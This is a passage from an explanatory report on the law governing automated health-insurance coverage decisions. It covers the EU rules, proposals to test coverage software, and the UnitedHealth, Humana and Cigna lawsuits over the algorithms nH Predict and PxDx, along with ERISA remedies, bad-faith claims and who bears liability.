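The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing to pay for someone's surgery would almost certainly have such an effect. The law allows exceptions, for example when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, but decisions that use health data generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Companies that rely on an exception must still have safeguards, which usually include letting the patient ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

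The EU's top court has partly closed the loophole in the word "solely". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that calculating a score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same logic, an insurer whose doctors nearly always follow a program's recommendation might be making automated decisions, even if a doctor signs each one, though this is only an inference from a case about loans.

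Germany has an exception for insurance. An insurer may automate a decision that grants what the customer asked for. It may also automate some refusals based on binding fee schedules for treatment, as long as the customer can have a person reconsider the decision. The exception resembles the American laws that let software approve care but allow only a clinician to refuse it.

The EU's AI Act lists software that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance as "high-risk," but it doesn't specifically mention software that decides private insurance claims. A program that raises Dana's premium by 5% could therefore face stricter rules than one that refuses to cover her rehabilitation. The list does include software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, including health care, so a public health insurer's system is more likely to count as high-risk.

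In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain that an organization using a high-risk system must assign people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" to oversee it, monitor the system and keep its logs. The American statutes above deal more with a reviewer's license than with whether she can overrule the software without getting into trouble. Breaking the EU rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, compared with $5,000 in Alabama.

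None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation published on July 24, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The rules for the uses on this list, including insurance pricing, will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

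### Testing the software instead

Oliva argues that the software insurers use to make coverage decisions should pass a safety review before use and be monitored afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires this for some software that doctors use to diagnose and treat patients. Coverage software usually gets no such review, and companies protect it as a trade secret. Oliva suggests that the FDA could treat software that controls access to treatment as a medical device, or that Congress could change the law to classify it as one.

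Testing can reveal patterns that a reviewer with one file can't see, and can do so before they harm anyone. Suppose a regulator gives an insurer's software 1,000 requests that independent doctors have agreed the plan should cover, and the software recommends refusing 20. The overall error rate is only 2%, but if those 20 are all the patients whose knees lock, the software is wrong about every patient in that group. A useful test would report results for different groups of patients and include pairs of files that differ in a single fact, as InsClaimBench does.

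Some states require a little testing. In Illinois, physicians have to confirm that automated reviews give results consistent with the insurer's criteria before the insurer uses new criteria. This would catch a programming mistake but not a bad rule, because software that correctly applies a list that omits locking knees would pass. California requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically but doesn't set a minimum accuracy. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which regulators can ask insurers for evidence of testing and audits.

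The FDA may not be the best agency for the job. It knows a lot about medical devices but less about insurance contracts, and whether a plan covers Dana's scan depends on terms that can change every January. A slow approval process could also delay fixing a known error. State insurance regulators could test more often, using made-up requests that reflect each plan's current rules.

Testing the software alone would still miss mistakes by the people who use it. A regulator could send the same made-up requests through the insurer's normal process, including its reviewers, and count how many the insurer wrongly refuses. That would also show whether the legally required clinicians are correcting anything. Testing can't replace those clinicians, because no set of test files will include every unusual patient, and real files have missing pages that a reviewer might notice and ask for.

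Legislators may prefer requiring a clinician to requiring a test partly because it is simpler. An insurer can comply by hiring doctors, and a regulator can check their licenses. Requiring a test means someone has to decide how many wrongful denials are acceptable, and none of the four statutes in the table sets a number.

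## Who is liable for a wrong automated decision?

The laws on human review mostly leave enforcement to regulators. American courts have no special category of claim for mistakes by coverage software, so a patient who has lost money or health through a wrongful denial has to sue under older law on contracts, insurance and employee benefits. Her chances of success depend mainly on her type of coverage.

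### What a patient can sue for

| Coverage | What a patient can usually recover | Damages for harm to health |
|---|---|---|
| Private employer plan | The benefit, or a court order about how the plan handles claims | No |
| Marketplace plan | The benefit, plus damages for bad faith in many states | Sometimes |
| Medicare Advantage | The benefit, after Medicare's own appeals; perhaps damages for a broken contract | Unsettled |
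| Traditional Medicare | The benefit, after Medicare's own appeals | No |
| Medicaid | The care or the payment, through a state hearing and then a court | Rarely |

Roughly, an insurer acts in bad faith if it refuses a claim without a reasonable basis and either knows this or doesn't care. Damages for bad faith can go well beyond the unpaid bill and may cover distress.

Workers in private employer plans can't sue for bad faith because ERISA overrides these state claims. Suppose Dana's employer plan wrongly stops paying for her stay in a rehabilitation center. If she pays $5,000 to stay another ten days, she can sue to get the $5,000 back. If she can't afford to stay, goes home and breaks her hip in a fall, she has no bill for the plan to repay, and ERISA gives her no damages for the hip. People who go without care can recover less money than those who could pay for it themselves.

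*Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) describes two Supreme Court decisions that explain this result. In 1987 the Court held that ERISA overrides state bad-faith claims about employee benefits. In 2004 it extended this to any state claim, whatever its name, that seeks a remedy for the denial of a plan's benefits. One of the patients in the 2004 case, Ruby Calad, had to leave the hospital soon after surgery because a Cigna nurse decided that she didn't qualify for a longer stay. She had complications and had to return. The Court pointed out that she could have paid for the extra days and sued for the money, or asked a judge for an immediate order, but few people who have just had surgery could do either.

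ERISA lets patients ask for a court order that changes how a plan handles claims. Judges can sometimes order a company that manages a plan to pay for a loss it caused, but this remedy is narrower than ordinary damages.

### UnitedHealth's promise that doctors decide

The families of two dead Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long patients will stay in a nursing facility. The case is known as *Lokken*, after one of the two patients. More patients joined, and together the plaintiffs made seven claims under state law. Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) let two of those claims continue.

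Tunheim first had to decide whether the patients had sued too early. Medicare law normally requires patients to go through four levels of appeal before suing, and none of these patients had finished. He excused them, partly because they alleged that the system made finishing impossible. They said UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever someone won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the last level. Tunheim assumed these allegations were true, as a judge must at this stage, but he did not find that the company had done either thing.

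He then considered which of the claims federal law displaces. Since 2003, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans have displaced "any State law or regulation" on the same subject, except rules on licensing and solvency. Before then, they displaced only state rules that were inconsistent with them. Federal standards can now displace a state rule even if it imposes identical requirements.

Five of the claims, including the one for bad faith, failed for this reason. To decide the bad-faith claim, the court would have had to ask whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. Federal rules already govern how these plans make coverage decisions.

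The breach of contract claim survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The court can compare what UnitedHealth did with what it promised, without applying any state standard for good claims handling. A related claim that UnitedHealth broke the duty of good faith, which the law reads into every contract, also survived.

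This theory has odd consequences. A patient could win without proving that she needed the care, because the broken promise was about who would make the decision. For the same reason, she could lose if a doctor actually made the decision, even if it was a very bad one. UnitedHealth could also remove the promise from next year's documents. Federal rules would still require a qualified professional to review the denial, but patients generally can't sue to enforce those rules directly.

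### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

The patients' lawyers need UnitedHealth's records to show who made the decisions. The company proposed to start with the narrow question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the patients named in the suit. The court refused because the patients want to represent everyone in the same position. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ruled on seven groups of documents (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

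| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on its purpose, development and use; the names of its developers | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Policies and training | Those for nursing facility claims since January 2017 | Those for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to manage this care, and on the savings it expected | The general revenue and profits of its businesses |
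| Staff | Reviews, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records of its AI review board; government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The company must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators who took part in denying coverage to 300 possible class members, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The patients' lawyers can then ask the directors and coordinators how long they spent on each file and what happened if they disagreed with the forecast.

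Withholding the source code makes sense under the contract theory, because the code could show how nH Predict matches one patient with another but not whether a doctor opened the chart. Without the code, though, the lawsuit may never properly test how accurate the forecasts are. UnitedHealth must produce its own analyses of the tool, which may include accuracy tests, but ArentFox Schiff expects that the public won't see these documents.

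The limit on facilities is harder to defend. The patients offered no evidence against UnitedHealth's statement that it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term hospitals, so the magistrate judge excluded both. But she also relied on the rise in denials that the Senate found, and those two kinds of facility account for much of it. Their records could help show whether nH Predict caused the rise or the company became stricter everywhere, and might well support UnitedHealth's defense.

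### Humana and the price of a broken promise

Humana's members have brought a similar case over nH Predict in Kentucky. In August 2025 the judge let four of their eight claims continue, in the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025). They are breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping someone else's money) and fraud. (One sentence of the opinion says that federal law displaces the unjust enrichment claim, but the reasoning and the final order let it go ahead.)

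The Kentucky judge treated most of the case as a dispute about what members had bought. The members say they paid for individual assessment by medical professionals and got an algorithm instead. On this view, they don't have to prove that any denial was wrong, and people who never filed a claim can join. They make a similar fraud claim, alleging that Humana hid its use of the algorithm and that they would have paid less or gone elsewhere if they had known.

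The theory makes it easier to get into court but may not bring the injured patients much money. If a member pays $20 a month and a jury decides that individual review was worth a tenth of that, she would recover $24 for a year. A million members would recover $24 million, which is enough to matter to an insurer, but a member who lost three weeks of nursing care would get the same $24 as one who was never ill.

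Patients who want compensation for the denial itself are supposed to finish their Medicare appeals before they sue, but here too the judge excused the plaintiffs. One of them, Sharon Merkley, says that Humana refused the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. If that is true, another appeal seems unlikely to have helped her.

Humana argues in the parties' *Rule 26f Report* (2025) that a court would have to examine each person's medical records and nH Predict results to find out who was harmed. If the judge agrees, the case may not qualify as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. That could end the premium claims, because hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $24. Humana also still argues that federal law displaces all the remaining claims.

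### Cigna and the doctor who pushes the button

The patients suing Cigna over PxDx, the process that compares diagnosis and procedure codes, have employer coverage, so ERISA applies. Six of them made three kinds of claim. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California treated each kind differently in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

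Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because none of the patients had identified the plan terms that covered their care. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, had quoted a Cigna medical policy under which her ultrasound seemed to qualify. But that policy is a guideline Cigna uses to decide claims, not the plan itself. He gave the patients a chance to correct this drafting fault in their complaint.

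The judge let some of the patients continue with a claim that Cigna had broken its duties as a fiduciary, which must follow the plan's terms and act in its members' interests. The patients argued that the plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx to deny claims.

Drozd rejected this argument. He assumed that the plan gave Cigna, as its administrator, a lot of freedom to interpret the terms, but he found that even then Cigna couldn't read them to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also took the patients' account as true, including the average of 1.2 seconds per claim, so Cigna can still try to prove that its doctors did more than the patients say.

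The third claim used California's law against unfair competition, which lets people sue over business practices that break other laws. California allows only a licensed clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd thought the patients had adequately alleged a violation. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employer plans, but not those that regulate insurance. He concluded that California's rule regulates insurance because it changes what insurers can sell. For example, they can't offer Californians a lower premium in return for letting software decide what is medically necessary.

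Other courts don't have to follow this ruling. It could still help workers whose employers buy insurance for them, but not workers in self-funded plans.

The patients also want Cigna to give up money it gained through PxDx, but the remedy Drozd clearly approved under ERISA was a court order to change how Cigna handles claims. They could therefore win the fiduciary claim without getting their own bills paid.

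### Proving that software was used

Drozd removed three of the six patients, including Kisting-Leung, from the fiduciary and unfair-competition claims because the evidence showed that PxDx had not reviewed their bills. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients replied that Cigna often conceals its use of PxDx, but had no evidence of this. The refusal to pay for their care could still support a claim for benefits, but not a complaint about a process that Cigna hadn't applied to them.

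Another patient, Randall Rentsch, sued Cigna in July 2023 after reading ProPublica's article about PxDx. Cigna had refused his insurance claim in February 2018, and a letter he received in 2016 had mentioned PxDx. His plan allowed three years to sue for benefits, and California law allowed four years to sue for unfair competition, so he had missed both deadlines. His fiduciary claim survived because its three-year limit starts only when a patient actually knows about the violation, and a letter naming an unfamiliar program didn't prove that he knew.

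So a patient may be unable to show that software took part if she gets no letter, or may run out of time if she gets one she doesn't understand. Dana therefore has another reason to ask for her claim file as soon as she gets a denial, and insurers have another reason to explain plainly in denial letters what the software did.

The dispute in the UnitedHealth case is over how much nH Predict influenced coverage decisions. The company admits using the tool to plan discharges, so a forecast in the file doesn't show whether a doctor made the decision. Lawyers would need to know whether the doctor saw the forecast, what else she read, and how often she and her colleagues approved more days than the tool predicted.

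### Where the cases stand

As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether UnitedHealth, Humana or Cigna did what the patients allege. The rulings so far concern which claims can continue and which documents the companies must produce.

| | UnitedHealth (*Lokken*) | Humana (*Barrows*) | Cigna (*Kisting-Leung*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Medicare Advantage | Medicare Advantage | Employer plans |
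| Claims that continued | Contract, good faith | Contract, good faith, unjust enrichment, fraud | Fiduciary duty, unfair competition |
| Patients' request for a class action | Due December 31, 2026 | Delayed from June 2026 | Due October 29, 2026, on the proposed schedule |
| Trial | Ready about December 6, 2027 | – | November 30, 2027 |

The UnitedHealth dates come from *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026). In the Humana case, both sides were still exchanging documents in May, according to that month's *Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, 2026). The patients needed more time to prepare their request for a class action, according to a later order from the same court.

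Only two named patients, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, remained in the Cigna case by August 2026. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers in the case are sharing witnesses with a second class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, in Connecticut.

If these cases go to trial in late 2027, it will be about four years after the patients sued. Several patients in the UnitedHealth case have already died. The cases could also settle, which could leave the main legal questions unanswered.

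### When the government sues

The Labor Department can enforce ERISA itself, as it did against the claims administrator it accused of automatically denying claims in bulk. That case ended in a settlement that included a fund for patients, so it didn't establish what ERISA requires when software reviews a claim.

A government case avoids some of the difficulties the Cigna patients faced. The department can investigate an administrator's whole process, so its case doesn't depend on whether one woman kept a letter. It can also seek payment for people who never knew they had a claim. But patients can't make the department sue, and it has far fewer investigators than there are employer plans.

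### Is automatic denial bad faith?

Under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim and loses in court pays roughly what it already owed. States developed the law of bad faith to make wrongful refusals more expensive. In an example from Schwarcz, Travelers accused a Connecticut homeowner of trying to burn down his own house, although a fire official had found the fire accidental. A jury awarded him $1.5 million for breach of contract and emotional distress.

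Awards like this are exceptional, but even rare ones can make wrongful refusals unprofitable. An insurer that saved $11,000 each time it wrongly refused a hospital stay would lose money on average if more than about one in 136 of those patients won $1.5 million.

In almost every state, a patient must show that the insurer's decision was wrong before she can recover for bad faith. A careless investigation alone usually isn't enough. Schwarcz wants courts to give more weight to how the insurer reached its decision, and to treat a heavily automated denial without meaningful human review as "powerful evidence" of bad faith. States could go further and let patients sue over a flawed process even when the denial was correct.

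He argues that such a process does harm whatever the result. A patient who uploads documents that no one reads has had no real chance to explain herself, and she learns that her illness didn't merit anyone's attention. Research in courts, workplaces and hospitals has found that people care about being treated fairly as well as winning. Psychiatric patients facing involuntary commitment, for example, felt less coerced when staff listened to them and treated them with respect.

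Schwarcz takes the objections to requiring human review seriously. It costs money and could raise premiums. It could also make decisions less accurate, since research has found that people working with AI sometimes overrule it when it is right. Courts would have to decide what counts as "meaningful" review, and they couldn't settle that by looking at whether reviewers spent a minimum time on each case or how often they disagreed with the software. Each dispute might need months of document searches, so insurers could settle weak cases to avoid the expense.

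His answer is that judges can start with extreme cases and work out the rest gradually. The Cigna ruling gives him some support, because Drozd had little trouble deciding a case as extreme as 1.2 seconds. Insurers could also avoid most of the risk by automating approvals and leaving refusals to people. Lemonade, an insurer known for its use of AI, reported that software handled about 55% of its claim approvals without human help by the end of 2025.

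The argument is strongest when the use of automation is evidence about a wrong denial. An insurer can hardly say it had good reasons to refuse Dana's scan if nobody looked for the locking knee. The argument is weaker when the denial was right. If the imaging center bills twice for the same scan and software refuses the second bill, Dana has no loss that a court should compensate.

Even if state courts accepted the whole argument, it would not apply to the best-documented systems. ERISA bars bad-faith claims in employer plans, which cover more than 150 million people and include those in the Cigna case. The UnitedHealth ruling bars them in Medicare Advantage. The argument would mainly help people who buy their own health insurance and people with home, car, life or disability policies outside an employer plan. Schwarcz accepts that only Congress or federal regulators can provide a similar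 remedy for workers in employer plans.

### Insurer, employer, vendor or doctor?

Suppose Dana's employer pays for its workers' care itself and hires an insurer to handle the claims. The insurer buys software from a vendor. The software misses the line about Dana's locking knee, and Dr. Lee signs the refusal without opening the chart.

If Dana sues for the benefit and wins, the $240 comes from the plan, which her employer funds. The employer may have done nothing wrong except choose this insurer to administer the plan. But ERISA requires it to choose carefully and to monitor the insurer's performance. An employer that heard the insurer's doctors were signing denials in batches, and did nothing, could be in breach of that duty.

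The insurer is responsible for how it handles claims if the plan gives it power to decide them. Cigna didn't dispute that it was a fiduciary. Buying the software from someone else wouldn't remove that responsibility, because the duty to follow the plan belongs to the company that took on the job of deciding claims. UnitedHealth and Humana argued that Medicare patients should have sued the US health secretary instead, but the judges in both cases disagreed.

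The vendor is harder for Dana to hold liable, because she has no contract with it and a company that only supplies a program usually has no authority over her claim. naviHealth is a defendant in the UnitedHealth case, but UnitedHealth owns it, and it managed the care as well as supplying the tool. Humana used naviHealth as an outside contractor, and Humana's members sued only Humana. The insurer may be able to recover its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it. A vendor that makes the coverage decisions itself is more exposed to liability, since a court could treat it as a fiduciary too.

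Dr. Lee's signature protects the insurer only if she made the decision. In the UnitedHealth case, proof that doctors reviewed each patient individually could defeat the contract claim, even if some of them judged badly. Drozd's ruling suggests that a signature on a decision the software has already made protects the insurer much less. It may even hurt the insurer's case, because records of a doctor signing hundreds of denials in a few minutes are good evidence that she didn't read them.

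The signature exposes Dr. Lee to less risk than one might expect. None of the three lawsuits names an individual reviewer as a defendant. ERISA would probably block a state malpractice suit by Dana if it was really about denied benefits. Where ERISA doesn't apply, states differ on whether a doctor who only reviews a file owes the patient a duty of care. A state medical board might also discipline her, though boards differ on whether reviewing claims counts as practicing medicine.

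The reviewer could still have to testify under oath about what she read before she signed, because the March 2026 order makes UnitedHealth hand over contact details for reviewers like her. It would be unfair to hold her mainly responsible if her employer gave her 50 files an hour and punished her for disagreeing with the software. The company chose the workload and kept the savings, so it makes sense for the company to bear most of the liability.

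### Platforms are harder to sue

US law protects online platforms much more than insurers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents users from holding a platform liable for what other people post or for its decisions to remove posts. Platforms' terms of service also usually reserve broad rights to delete content and close accounts. Jasmine Ault would therefore find it hard to win a case in an American court over her lost Facebook account, whether software or a person closed it.

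Congress gave platforms immunity so that they could remove offensive material without fearing a lawsuit over each removal. Insurers have no comparable immunity, and they have sold a promise to pay. But ERISA limits what workers can recover so severely that the difference can be small in practice. Someone in Dana's position can sue her plan and win, but still receive no compensation for a broken hip.

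In the EU, platform users can seek compensation under the Digital Services Act for losses that a platform causes by breaking its duties under the act, such as the duty not to decide complaints by automation alone.
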